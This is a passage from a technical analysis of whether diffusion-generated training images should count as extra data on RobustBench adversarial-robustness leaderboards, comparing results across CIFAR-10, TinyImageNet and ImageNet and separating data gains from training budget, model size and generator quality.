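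The paper claims the record "in the category of not using any extra real world data" and cites the RobustBench paper for the category. Sehwag, Chiang and Mittal are authors of both papers.

### The case for "yes"

The simplest argument for counting generated images as extra data is that the classifier trains on far more images. Pan, Tang and colleagues come closest to making this argument openly in *Rethinking RobustBench*. They note that the generated sets are orders of magnitude larger than the original training sets, and ask whether models trained on them have an "implicit information advantage" over others. Their specific concern is that the generated images resemble the test images.

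The number of generated images is, by itself, a weak reason to count them as extra data. CutMix can also produce a practically unlimited number of distinct images, and a million BigGAN images added only about a point and a half. Good generated images stand out because they are not slight variations on particular training images. Rebuffi and colleagues say this is why they help more than hand-designed distortions, which stay close to the original image.

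A better argument concerns prior knowledge, and it comes from the theory of Xing, Song and Cheng. They study regression, where the mathematics is tractable. Suppose that an output depends linearly on an input $X$ with coefficients $\theta_0$, and that $X$ is Gaussian with covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The best model for clean inputs is $\theta_0$, whatever $\Sigma$ is. Under attack, the best model is

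$$\theta_\epsilon = \big(I + c_\epsilon \Sigma^{-1}\big)^{-1}\theta_0$$

for some positive number $c_\epsilon$. It relies less on directions in which the inputs vary little, because an attacker can easily imitate such small variations. A robust learner therefore has to know how the inputs are distributed, which an ordinary learner can mostly ignore.

This explains why unlabelled or generated inputs matter so much more for robust training. It also shows how a generator can add information beyond the original data. If its designer knows something about the form of the distribution, a generator fitted to the original data can use that knowledge, which plain adversarial training cannot easily do. Xing and colleagues give parametric modelling assumptions as an example.

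The paper splits the remaining error into two parts, one from mistakes in the pseudo-labels and one from the mismatch between generated and real inputs. The pseudo-label error matters less as attacks get stronger. The mismatch error vanishes with enough samples from a perfect generator, but not with a poor one. The main theorem assumes that the generator is independent of the training data, which is not the case on CIFAR-10. The paper covers a generator fitted to the same data only in an example.

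The architecture of a diffusion model plausibly acts as an assumption of this kind. Researchers developed it over years of work on many sets of photographs, so it reflects facts about images that the 50,000 training images do not supply. In the terms of *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, a pipeline with such an outside influence is not "information-closed", and the data-processing inequality no longer limits the information in its output to what the training set contains. But a Wide ResNet classifier also has assumptions about images built into it, and nobody marks an entry as using extra data for that reason. Prior knowledge is a good reason to record which generator an entry used, but not to count the generated samples as extra data, because by the same reasoning every entry with a Wide ResNet would use extra data too.

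The argument I​ find hardest to answer would be that an entry without generated images faces a different task.

The training method of an entry without additional images has to cope with robust overfitting on 50,000 images, while a good generator removes most of that problem before the method is applied. Rebuffi and colleagues found that robust accuracy stayed stable late in training with DDPM images, as it does with external ones. New entries can avoid the disadvantage by using the generated images that Gowal and colleagues published, but the 50 existing entries without additional images would need retraining.

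### Real and generated images under one recipe

If generated images are only augmentation, they should behave differently from external photographs. Rebuffi and colleagues provide the best test, because they trained the same networks with no added images, with one million DDPM images, and with the 500,000 external images from Carmon and colleagues. They tested each setup with CutMix and, separately, with the usual padding and random cropping.

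| Network and augmentation | Neither | 1M generated | 500,000 external |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10, pad and crop | 54.44% | 60.73% | 63.05% |
| WRN-28-10, CutMix | 57.50% | 60.73% | 62.06% |
| WRN-70-16, pad and crop | 57.17% | 63.58% | 65.88% |
| WRN-70-16, CutMix | 60.07% | 64.20% | 66.56% |

Only the last two columns share the same training settings. Runs with generated or external images used batches of 1,024, 800 epochs, a smoothly falling learning rate and, unless stated otherwise, three original images for every seven added ones. Runs with neither used batches of 512, 400 epochs and a learning rate that dropped once, two-thirds of the way through. The two groups also differed in how they averaged the network's weights over time. By these figures, the runs with added images had twice the training budget, 40 million image presentations instead of 20 million. The 2021 paper by Gowal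 and colleagues gives the same accuracies for the pad-and-crop runs with generated images but states 400 epochs, which would make the budgets equal, and neither paper shows which number is correct.

The gap between generated and external images is therefore the more reliable result. External images do better in all four rows, by 1.33 to 2.36 points, although there are half as many of them. This fits the data-processing argument, since only the external images contain new observations. With pad and crop, generated images give nearly three-quarters of the gain from external ones, but the doubt about budgets applies to this figure.

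The CutMix results support counting generated images as extra data. CutMix adds about three points when there are no additional images. On the larger network, it adds 0.62 points with generated images and 0.68 with external ones. On the smaller network, it adds nothing with generated images and lowers the score by about a point with external ones. Both kinds of image make CutMix largely redundant, so for measuring what a training method contributes, generated images act much like external data.

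### The question behind each definition

Much of the disagreement appears only in how papers label their tables. *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) lists a run with ten million generated images under "additional data", while noting that the generators were trained only on the original training set. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Contrastive Guided Diffusion Process* (2022) counts $n$ real and $\tilde n$ generated images as a larger training set of $n + \tilde n$ samples. Neither paper gives a reason for its label. Sehwag and colleagues call generated images "additional data from proxy distributions" but still place their results in the category for methods without extra real-world data. Wang and colleagues avoid the problem by using an "External" column in one table and a "Generated" column in others.

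Leaving generated images out of "extra data" makes sense if the question is how robust a classifier anyone can build from 50,000 labelled images by any method. That question matters in practice when more real images are expensive, private or, like 80 Million Tiny Images, withdrawn. Under this definition, the rise from 57.14% to 66.10% counts entirely as progress, as does the next record, 70.69%, which Wang and colleagues reached with a WRN-70-16 and 50 million EDM images. They kept almost the same training pipeline as Rebuffi and colleagues and mainly replaced the generator. Their model also beat every earlier entry with external data, so a cross in the extra-data column no longer indicates a weaker class of model.

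Counting generated images as extra data suits comparisons of how well training methods use a given set of images. Both record models used TRADES, which dates from 2019, so their gains came from more and better images and longer training, not from a new training method. A researcher with a new loss function needs this second definition. If the new loss reaches 59% on the original 50,000 images, it beats every CIFAR-10 entry trained under the same restriction, but it would rank 38th on RobustBench, behind models whose only advantage may be their additional images.

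## Outside data that enters through the generator or a pretrained part

The argument that generated images add no new information assumes that the generator learned only from the benchmark's training set. If the generator learned from a larger collection, the classifier can benefit from photographs it was never trained on. A pretrained network can have the same effect if it supplies starting weights, labels images or takes part in the final decision.

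The data-processing inequality shows what changes. As before, $\Theta$ stands for everything unknown about real images, $S$ for the training set and $G$ for the generated images. Let $W$ be the outside images used to train the generator. $G$ now depends on $\Theta$ through both $S$ and $W$, so the term that used to be zero only has an upper limit:

$$I(\Theta; G \mid S) \;\le\; I(\Theta; W \mid S)$$

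The right-hand side is the information that the outside images add to the training set, and the classifier can learn some of it from the generated images.

### Two generators for TinyImageNet

TinyImageNet contains 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, with 500 small training images per class. Wang and colleagues trained two WRN-28-10 classifiers on it, each with one million generated images. For the first, they trained an EDM generator only on TinyImageNet's 100,000 training images. For the second, they used an EDM generator already trained on all of ImageNet to produce images of the 200 classes. The table also includes two runs by Gowal and colleagues, one of which used a DDPM generator trained on ImageNet. All the runs use a perturbation limit of 8/255.

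| Generator and its training set | Original images in each batch | Batch size | Epochs | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 512 | 400 | 51.56% | 21.56% |
| EDM, TinyImageNet | 40% | 512 | 400 | 53.62% | 23.40% |
| DDPM, ImageNet | 30% | 1,024 | 800 | 60.95% | 26.66% |
| EDM, ImageNet | 20% | 512 | 400 | 65.19% | 31.30% |

Robust accuracy was 1.84 points higher with images from the TinyImageNet generator than without generated images. Replacing that generator with the ImageNet one raised it by another 7.90 points, about four-fifths of the total gain.

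The two EDM runs used the same network, batch size, number of epochs and number of generated images. Both also processed about 40 million images, counting repeats, because Wang and colleagues set the length of an epoch by the size of the original training set. But the runs mixed original and generated images in different ratios. At 40% original images, the classifier trains on each original about 160 times, and at 20% about 80 times. The difference in ratio probably explains little of the gap. A better generator usually justifies a larger share of generated images, so the change of generator may account for part of the change in ratio.

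The generators are harder to compare. ImageNet has roughly 1,300 photographs per class, so the second generator learned from more pictures of the 200 classes and from pictures of 800 others. It was probably also larger and trained for longer. The 7.90 points therefore reflect all the differences between the two generators, plus the change in mixing ratio. Isolating the effect of the outside photographs would require training the same generator for the same number of steps on each dataset, then using the same mixing ratio for both classifiers.

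The DDPM result suggests that the outside photographs matter a good deal. On CIFAR-10, where both generators learned from the same images, EDM images give better classifiers than DDPM images. On TinyImageNet, when only the older DDPM has learned from ImageNet, its images give the better classifier, by 3.26 points. However, that classifier was trained with twice the batch size and for twice as many epochs, which may account for some of the lead.

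RobustBench has no TinyImageNet table. If it had one that followed its usual convention, both EDM runs would get a cross and the same footnote about one million synthetic images, although only one of them used outside data. The difference can also be hard to see in a paper. In their abstract, Gowal and colleagues describe generators trained "solely on the original training set" and include TinyImageNet among their benchmarks, so someone who read only the abstract would assume that the TinyImageNet generator followed the same rule. Wang and colleagues state the exception openly.

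### Composite entries

MixedNUTS and adaptive smoothing, the two CIFAR-10 entries that mix a robust network with a more accurate, non-robust one, bring in outside data through the accurate network. If $p_i$ is the probability that the robust network gives to class $i$ and $q_i$ the probability from the accurate network, the composite uses

$$(1-\alpha)\,q_i + \alpha\,p_i, \qquad \tfrac12 \le \alpha \le 1$$

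Under attack, the accurate network may put all its probability on a wrong class $j$. The composite still prefers the correct class $y$ to $j$ if $\alpha p_y > (1-\alpha) + \alpha p_j$, which means

$$p_y - p_j > \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$$

The robust network therefore has to be confident when it is right, and it should be unsure when it is wrong on a clean image so that the accurate network's prediction prevails. Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, found this pattern in a robust ResNet-18. The gap between its top two probabilities averaged 0.774 on attacked images it labelled correctly and 0.434 on clean images it mislabelled.

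Adaptive smoothing uses a third network to choose $\alpha$ for each image. *MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) keeps $\alpha$ fixed and instead transforms the robust network's outputs with a three-parameter formula that exaggerates the difference between high-confidence and low-confidence predictions.

Both CIFAR-10 entries use a ResNet-152 as their accurate network. For adaptive smoothing, Bai, Anderson and colleagues took a published model pretrained on ImageNet-21k (about 14 million labelled photographs) and fine-tuned it to 98.50% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. MixedNUTS uses one from the same source with the same accuracy. This pretraining is almost certainly why both entries have a tick, since the robust networks inside them have crosses when listed on their own.

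The next table compares each composite with its robust network alone.

| Composite | Clean accuracy: robust part → composite | Robust accuracy: robust part → composite |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive smoothing, CIFAR-10 | 93.25% → 95.23% | 70.69% → 68.06% |
| MixedNUTS, CIFAR-10 | 93.27% → 95.19% | 71.07% → 69.71% |
| Adaptive smoothing, CIFAR-100 | 75.22% → 85.21% | 42.67% → 38.72% |
| MixedNUTS, CIFAR-100 | 75.22% → 83.08% | 42.67% → 41.80% |
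| MixedNUTS, ImageNet | 78.92% → 81.48% | 59.56% → 58.50% |

Adding the pretrained network raises clean accuracy and lowers robust accuracy in every row. The extra-data tick is accurate, but these entries rank high because of the robust networks inside them, not because of external data. On CIFAR-10, those robust networks were trained on original and generated images.

Mixing also works without outside data, though robust accuracy can fall more. In a smaller CIFAR-10 experiment, Bai, Anderson and colleagues combined an ordinary ResNet-18 with the original TRADES model. Clean accuracy rose from 84.92% to 91.51%, while robust accuracy fell from 53.09% to 42.78%. In a separate test, Bai, Zhou and colleagues mixed two WRN-34-10 networks, one trained normally and one with TRADES, and got a better balance of clean and robust accuracy than by retraining with different TRADES weights. The better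 balance is therefore a method gain. It is unknown how much of the leaderboard entries' clean accuracy comes from ImageNet-21k, because measuring that would require testing the same composite with an accurate network trained only on CIFAR.

### Pretraining and web data on ImageNet

What counts as extra data depends on the benchmark. On the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, ImageNet weights count, and the entry by Hendrycks and colleagues is flagged for using them. On the ImageNet leaderboard, the same weights would not count, and the flag applies only to larger collections such as ImageNet-21k.

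Bai, Zhou and colleagues describe MixedNUTS as the first robust ImageNet model to use pretraining sets that large. Its accurate part, a large convolutional network called ConvNeXt V2-L, has 86.18% clean accuracy and no robustness. By the CIFAR convention, MixedNUTS should have an extra-data tick on ImageNet too. But the submission field does not mention pretraining, so a cross on an ImageNet entry is weak evidence that the model's starting weights came from ImageNet alone.

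Some newer work trains on web data directly. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* introduces AdvXL, a less compute-intensive form of adversarial training for very large networks. An AdvXL model trained with DataComp-1B, a collection of more than a billion captioned web images, set new AutoAttack records on ImageNet. That model should clearly be marked as using extra data.

Generated images make it harder to tell whether a result depends on outside data. *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports 71.54% robust accuracy on ImageNet and credits generated data and larger models, but its abstract doesn't name the generator or its training set. If the generator was trained only on ImageNet, the result shows how much robustness a fixed dataset can yield, whereas AdvXL is the fairer comparison if the generator was trained on web images.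 The accuracy figure alone doesn't show that recent robust training has moved to web-trained generators.

Text-to-image generators, which produce a picture from a written description, are the obvious candidates, because developers usually train them on huge collections of captioned web images. The evidence on how well their pictures train ImageNet classifiers comes mostly from ordinary, non-robust training, and it is mixed:

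- Yu et al. (2025), in *Diversify, Don't Fine-Tune*, raised clean accuracy by 1.20 to 2.35 points, using varied prompts and up to six times as many generated images as ImageNet has real ones.
- *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Images for Model Training* (2024) reports that adding generated images helps supervised classifiers much less than adding real ones, mainly because the generators cannot produce certain concepts. Generated images were more promising where real ones were scarce, for instance with fewer than half a million from ImageNet.
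- *When Pretty Isn’t Useful* (2026) compares thirteen open generators from 2022 to 2025. The newer ones make better-looking pictures but worse training data. Detailed prompts can help, but they also make the pictures less varied.

CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet each have well under half a million images, so web-trained generators might help more there than on ImageNet. The effect may also differ for robust training, which depends more on how the inputs are distributed. A web-trained generator may not improve a classifier, but using one removes the main reason for giving the entry a cross.

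Outside data can influence a generator even when all its training images come from the benchmark. *SARA* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extends a technique that speeds up diffusion model training by matching the model's internal representations to those of a pretrained encoder, a network that turns images into numerical descriptions. One common encoder, DINOv2, learned from 142 million images. A generator matched to DINOv2 would still gain some information from those images, even if it trained only on ImageNet.

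Information can also pass from a generator to a classifier without generated images. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) adds a module that aligns the classifier's internal representations with those of a diffusion model. This improved clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. A footnote that counts only generated images would leave out this contribution.

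### Listing the training data of every component

A reader can check for outside data by writing down the training sets of:

- the robust classifier, including any weights it started from;
- the generator, including any encoder that guided its training;
- the classifiers that pseudo-label or filter the added images;
- any network whose internal representations the robust classifier learns to match;
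- any network that takes part in the final decision.

Anything on the list besides the benchmark's own training set is outside data. Applied to four models from above, the check gives:

| Model | Generator's training set | Labels for generated images | Other component | Outside data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | classifier trained on CIFAR-10 | none | none |
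| Wang and colleagues, TinyImageNet, 23.40% | TinyImageNet | class requested from the generator | none | none |
| Wang and colleagues, TinyImageNet, 31.30% | ImageNet | class requested from the generator | none | ImageNet |
| Adaptive smoothing, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | class requested from the generator | ResNet-152 pretrained on ImageNet-21k | ImageNet-21k |

The pseudo-labelling classifier is easy to overlook because it isn't part of the final model and doesn't supply images. The labeller that Gowal and colleagues used was 95.68% accurate on CIFAR-10, while the ResNet-152 in the composite entries reaches 98.50%. A group that labelled with the ResNet-152 instead would cut the share of wrong labels by more than half on images like those in the test set, and the leaderboard would not record the change. The effect on robust accuracy would probably be small. When Gowal and colleagues tested a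 labeller that was about 21 points less accurate, robust accuracy fell by just under four points. At that rate, a labeller nearly three points better would add about half a point, still enough to change the order of closely ranked entries.

Networks used only to choose between finished generators can stay off the list. Wang and colleagues, for example, chose their CIFAR-100 generator by its FID score, which relies on a network trained on ImageNet, so ImageNet could influence the result. But choosing the best of, say, 100 saved versions of a generator passes on at most $\log_2 100$ bits, or about seven, which is negligible next to what a generator can learn from a million photographs.

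## Training budget, model size and generator quality as hidden differences

Two entries that use no outside data can still differ in training length, network size and the quality of their generated images. RobustBench lists the network's name and the number of generated images, but not the training length or the generator. Groups that add more images usually also train for longer and often use larger networks, so comparing entries with and without additional images mixes the effect of the images with the effects of training length and network size.

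### Why longer training comes with more images

Robust overfitting is the main reason. Wang and colleagues trained WRN-28-10 classifiers on CIFAR-10 for either 400 or 800 epochs, with and without 20 million EDM images, using a batch size of 2,048. The table gives robust accuracy with early stopping.

| | 400 epochs | 800 epochs | Effect of doubling the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No generated images | 54.57% | 53.13% | −1.44 |
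| 20 million generated images | 63.69% | 65.66% | +1.97 |
| Data gain | 9.12 | 12.53 | |

The runs without generated images peaked at epochs 86 and 88, so most of their training came after the best checkpoint, and robust accuracy ended below 45%. A group without additional images has no reason to train for longer, while a group with them can gain about two points by doubling the run. The gain from extra data therefore depends on training length, so neither 9.12 nor 12.53 is the single correct value.

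A short run, in turn, cannot make full use of a large set of images. With 30% original images in each batch, 400 epochs include 14 million draws from the generated set. If the draws are random and with replacement, $k$ draws from $M$ images reach on average

$$M\left(1 - e^{-k/M}\right)$$

different images. That is about 10 million from a set of 20 million, and only 12 million from a set of 50 million. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, report that Wang and colleagues did sample with replacement.

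In 400-epoch runs by Wang and colleagues, robust accuracy rose from 62.76% with 500,000 generated images to 63.35% with one million, 64.27% with 20 million and 64.53% with 50 million. They attribute the plateau to a network too small to use all the images. But 400 epochs is too short to train on most of the 50 million images, which may explain part of it.

Extra data is less closely linked to network size. In the runs by Rebuffi and colleagues, moving from a WRN-28-10 to a WRN-70-16 helped about equally with and without generated images, adding 2.85 points with a million of them and 2.73 with none. Groups with enough compute to train on 50 million images for 2,000 epochs can usually train a large network too, which may be enough to explain the link.

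### Equal cost per epoch, unequal cost overall

Wang and colleagues define an epoch by the size of the original training set, so each CIFAR-10 epoch shows the model 50,000 images, however many generated images are available. With 30% original images, that means 15,000 original and 35,000 generated. An epoch therefore takes the same amount of computation with 50 million generated images as with none, and they present this as making the comparison with baselines that use no generated data fair.

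The claim is correct for each epoch, and it holds for whole runs when the number of epochs is also the same. One such pair, with 400 epochs and batches of 512, gives 54.37% without generated images and 63.35% with a million, a data gain of 8.98 points. Most of the published baselines in the paper's main CIFAR-10 table, however, ran for only 110 to 200 epochs, while its own best WRN-28-10 ran for 2,400. Multiplying epochs by 50,000 gives the training budgets of the EDM runs:

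| Generated images | Batch size | Epochs | Training budget | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 512 | 400 | 20 million | 63.35% |
| 1 million | 1,024 | 800 | 40 million | 63.96% |
| 5 million | 2,048 | 1,600 | 80 million | 66.34% |
| 50 million | 2,048 | 1,600 | 80 million | 67.17% |
| 20 million | 2,048 | 2,400 | 120 million | 67.31% |

Between the top and bottom rows, the number of generated images rises twentyfold and the budget sixfold. A reader who knew only the image counts would put the whole 3.96-point gain down to data. Other runs in the paper make it possible to change one or two things at a time:

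| Change | Robust accuracy | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million → 20 million images | 63.35% → 64.27% | +0.92 |
| Batch 512 → 2,048, share of originals 30% → 20% | 64.27% → 63.69% | −0.58 |
| 400 → 2,400 epochs | 63.69% → 67.31% | +3.62 |

On this path, longer training contributes about four times as much as the additional images. That ratio depends on the order of the steps, since going from 5 million to 20 million images adds 0.22 points in 400-epoch runs and 0.80 in 1,600-epoch runs. A million images would probably not have supported 2,400 epochs as well as 20 million did, so some of the 3.62 points depends on having the larger set.

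The sets of one million and 20 million images differ in filtering as well as size. For the one-million set, Wang and colleagues generated five million images and kept the 20% of each class that an ordinary classifier labelled most confidently. They did not filter the larger sets.

The effect of batch size is unclear. In a separate test with five million images, robust accuracy rose from 63.90% with batches of 128 to 65.50% with batches of 2,048. But the test's result for batches of 512 was 65.21%, while the paper elsewhere gives 64.05% for what appears to be the same setup. Chance is unlikely to explain the 1.16-point difference, since five repeats of another run had a standard deviation of only 0.12 points.

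In the paper, each epoch of the WRN-28-10 took 3.45 minutes on four A100 GPUs with a batch size of 2,048. At that speed, 400 epochs take 23 hours and 2,400 take 138. Generating five million images took another 11 hours on four A100s, which implies 44 hours for 20 million. Including image generation, the smallest run in the table would take about 34 hours and the largest about 182, not counting the time to train the generator. The WRN-70-16 that reached 70.69% took nearly 14 days to train for 2,000 epochs on eight A100s.

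### DDPM against EDM

Holding the training budget fixed better isolates the generator's effect. With a WRN-28-10, one million generated images, batches of 1,024 and 800 epochs, Rebuffi and colleagues reached 60.73% robust accuracy using DDPM images, and Wang and colleagues reached 63.96% using EDM images, a difference of 3.23 points. If the DDPM run had 400 epochs, as the 2021 paper by Gowal and colleagues states, the better comparison is with the 400-epoch EDM run, and the difference is 2.62 points.

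Several things besides the generator may contribute:

- **Class labels.** The EDM model received a class and produced an image of it, so each image came with a label. The DDPM model had no class input, and an ordinary classifier pseudo-labelled its images.
- **Image selection.** The EDM images were the most confidently labelled fifth of a larger set. Any difference from the way Rebuffi and colleagues chose their DDPM images is part of the gap.
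- **Augmentation.** Wang and colleagues used only padding, cropping and flipping. This probably matters little, because the DDPM run reached 60.73% both with padding and cropping and with CutMix.
- **Smaller training settings.** Label smoothing, which replaces a fully certain training label with a slightly less certain one, added 0.52 points in the EDM runs.

An experiment in the paper's appendix helps to size these contributions. It uses an older diffusion model without class labels, whose images have an FID of 2.98, close to the 3.28 that the paper gives for the DDPM images. Lining it up with the other runs gives a path from one result to the other:

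| Generated images | Epochs | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DDPM, trained by Rebuffi and colleagues | 800 | 60.73% |
| Older diffusion model | 400 | 61.46% |
| EDM without class labels | 400 | 62.45% |
| EDM with class labels | 400 | 63.35% |
| EDM with class labels | 800 | 63.96% |

The move to EDM adds 0.99 points and class labels add 0.90. The remaining 1.34 of the 3.23 points come from everything else, including any differences in the training recipe. Most of these results are from single runs, and the older model is only a stand-in for DDPM, but they suggest that the better generator accounts for about two points, even if the gain from class labels is included.

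Large differences in image quality clearly affect robust accuracy. EDM generates an image in a chosen number of denoising steps. With five steps, the images have an FID of 35.54 and the classifier's robust accuracy is 57.78%. With 20 steps, the FID is 1.82 and robust accuracy is 63.35%. Beyond ten steps, robust accuracy varies by about half a point.

EDM's advantage also seems to grow with scale. Gowal and colleagues set their 66.10% record with 100 million DDPM images. With the same network, batch size and number of epochs, 50 million EDM images gave 70.69%. RobustBench's footnotes give these image counts, but readers can't judge the data's value from the counts alone.

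In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin question whether image quality is the main reason that generated images help. They note that generated images are easier to classify than real ones, and that classifiers trained on them concentrate the information they need in fewer dimensions. They leave the idea for future work. It is compatible with the results above, since easier images could help most when they are also realistic.

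### A scaling law for robust accuracy

Bartoldson and colleagues tried to measure all three influences together. They trained Wide ResNets of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million weights, on between 5 and 100 million generated images from seven generator settings. They then fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts the loss from the scale of the training run. With their constants filled in, it is

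$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89\,(1+F)^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48\,(1+F)^{0.16}$$

Here $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ the number of training images and $F$ the FID of the generated images. $L$ is the TRADES loss on the test set under a 40-step PGD attack. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the number of images grows. The third depends only on image quality and remains however large the other two become. A second fit converts the loss into robust accuracy, in percent:

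$$\text{accuracy} \approx 125.75 - 74.96\,L$$

This is accuracy under PGD, which tends to be about one point higher than under AutoAttack.

In these runs, the network trained on almost every image only once, so $D$ is both the number of different images and the training budget. This is standard for scaling laws, but it means the formula cannot separate their effects.

With perfect images ($F = 0$), an infinitely large network and unlimited data, the formula predicts a loss of 0.48 and robust accuracy of about 90%. With the best generator in the study, whose FID was 1.65, the limit is about 84%. An alternative formula in the same paper has a minimum loss of 0.52, which corresponds to about 87%. All of these limits are long extrapolations from models with around 70% robust accuracy, so the agreement between the formulas is only moderate support for them.

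Bartoldson and colleagues also compared the limit with human performance. Three members of the research group classified the 2,629 attacked images that their best model misclassified. Average human accuracy was 90.46%, assuming that people would classify all the other test images correctly. Some attacked images no longer look like their original class, so part of the remaining error may be impossible to remove. But three colleagues are a small sample, and the attacks targeted the network rather than people.

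### How the 73.71% entry came about

The leading CIFAR-10 entry, from Bartoldson and colleagues, is a WRN-94-16 with 366 million weights. They generated 100 million images with each of three generators and went through each set one and a half to two times, mixing in one original image for every seven generated ones. Training used 500 million image presentations, equivalent to 10,000 epochs of CIFAR-10. The previous record among ordinary Wide ResNets, 70.69% by Wang and colleagues, came from a model with 267 million weights trained on 100 million presentations. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of presentations, so the new model needed nearly seven times as much.

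Both models fit the formula well. It predicts 70.5% for the older one and 73.5% for the newer, if the newer model's images count as having the average FID of its three generators. Changing one quantity at a time gives a rough breakdown of the three-point gain:

| Change | Predicted gain |
|---|---|
| 100 million → 500 million presentations | 2.5 points |
| 267 million → 366 million weights | 0.3 points |
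| FID 1.82 → 1.75 | 0.1 points |

Most of the improvement therefore comes from the larger training budget and the additional images that came with it. Image quality contributes little here because it hardly changed. A larger change in quality would matter much more, since lowering the FID from 1.65 to zero would raise the limit by about six points. The breakdown is only approximate because it treats repeated and original images as new generated ones.

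Robustness can also improve without more compute. The formula implies that network size and the number of images should grow at about the same rate, and by that standard the 70.69% model was too large for its training budget. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same total compute to train a smaller network, a WRN-82-8 with 79 million weights, on more images, and reached 71.59%. They also matched the older record with 20% less training compute. These gains came from allocating resources better, as the TRADES loss was the same throughout.

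RobustBench gives the 73.71% and 71.59% entries the same footnote, which lists about 300 million synthetic images. The architecture column shows that the networks differ, but the table doesn't show that one took about seven times as much compute to train as the other.

### Longer training on the same images

The scaling law does not show whether a larger budget helps when the images stay the same. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence on this. Wu, Song and colleagues trained vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate, all with the same 50 million EDM images that Wang and colleagues had published. The models include ViT-B/2, with 85 million weights, and ViT-L/2, with 302 million.

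| Network | Epochs | Training budget | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/2 | 2,000 | 100 million | 71.31% |
| ViT-L/2 | 2,000 | 100 million | 72.17% |
| ViT-B/2 | 6,000 | 300 million | 72.52% |
| ViT-L/2 | 10,000 | 500 million | 74.97% |

Using the larger network adds 0.86 points at 2,000 epochs. Tripling the training budget adds 1.21 points for the smaller network, and increasing it fivefold adds 2.80 points for the larger one. None of these gains involves new images, so the number of generated images doesn't account for any of them.

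The model in the last row also scores 1.26 points higher than the leading RobustBench entry, with the same training budget and a sixth as many different images. The number of presentations may matter more than the number of different images, at least once there are tens of millions. The two groups used different architectures and optimisers, so the comparison isn't clean. But Wang and colleagues found something similar with a single architecture, where training on 20 million images for 2,400 epochs worked slightly better than training on 50 million for 1,600.

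The leaderboard also does not record the mixing ratio. When Wu and colleagues raised the share of generated images from 50% to 90% in 1,000-epoch runs of ViT-B/2, accuracy under PGD rose from 71.29% to 73.77%.

### Scaling on ImageNet

Doubling the training epochs increased the data gain on CIFAR-10 but reduced it on ImageNet, which has about 25 times as many original images. In the ImageNet runs by Gowal and colleagues, which used a ResNet-152, the gain fell from 2.27 to 0.86 points, probably because the model had not yet begun to overfit and could still learn from more passes over the real images.

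More recent results show larger gains from generated images than those reported in 2021. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* added four million generated images and raised a ConvNeXt-B from 49.40% to 54.34% and a ViT-B/16 from 51.62% to 54.88%. Both networks started from the weights of DINOv3, a pretrained image encoder, and the generator was much newer than DDPM, so either difference could help explain the larger gains.

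The highest ImageNet figures come from scaling data and model size together. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, AdvXL reached 71.0%, 11.4 points above the previous record, using a network with one billion weights and a dataset of one billion images. It also changed the training schedule to a low-compute first stage followed by a short intensive one. In *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, Wu and colleagues then reached 71.54% with more generated images and a larger network. They also changed the training strategy to reduce oscillations in the loss that led to overfitting. The 71.54% reflects all of these changes, so the gain from extra data cannot be isolated from that figure alone.

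Surveys of finished models have the same problem. *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* compares 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, and finds that robustness rises with the logarithm of both data volume and model size. But the models also differ in how they were trained, and they were tested with random perturbations, masks and image corruptions rather than AutoAttack, so the result provides little evidence of how much extra data helps adversarial training.

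*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), a study of text classifiers, measures how much compute adversarial training needs to bring an attack's success rate below 10%. In its spam-detection case study, the compute required grew roughly as model size to the power of 0.6, so a model ten times larger needed about four times the compute. Image classifiers may scale differently, but comparing the compute each method needs to reach the same robustness target would show when a higher rank had come from a longer run.

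## Whether gains from new methods survive when more data is used

Most of the improvements in the previous section came from more images, longer training or larger networks, with the same loss function. Papers on new training methods also report gains, usually of one or two points, but many measure them only for models trained on the original images. These gains may add to those from extra images or overlap with them. If they overlap, a method that clearly helps a model trained on CIFAR-10's 50,000 images could do almost nothing for one trained on 50 million.

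### Crossing methods with data

A crossed experiment can tell these cases apart. It needs four robust accuracies $A_{m,d}$, where $m$ is 0 for the baseline and 1 for the new method, and $d$ is 0 for the original images alone and 1 with additional images. Then

$$D = A_{0,1}-A_{0,0}, \qquad M_0 = A_{1,0}-A_{0,0}, \qquad M_1 = A_{1,1}-A_{0,1}, \qquad I = M_1 - M_0$$

$D$ is the data gain under the baseline, $M_0$ and $M_1$ are the method gains without and with additional images, and $I$ is the interaction. Making both changes at once improves robust accuracy by

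$$A_{1,1}-A_{0,0} = D + M_0 + I$$

If $I$ is zero, the two gains simply add up. If $I$ equals $-M_0$, the additional images have made the method redundant.

In their 2020 study, Gowal and colleagues ran this experiment on TRADES and MART, using a WRN-28-10 and the 500,000 external images from Carmon and colleagues. MART, from *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples* (2020), changes the loss for images that the network misclassifies.

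| Method | Without external images | With external images | Data gain | Method gain without | Method gain with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 50.80% | 58.41% | 7.61 | – | – |
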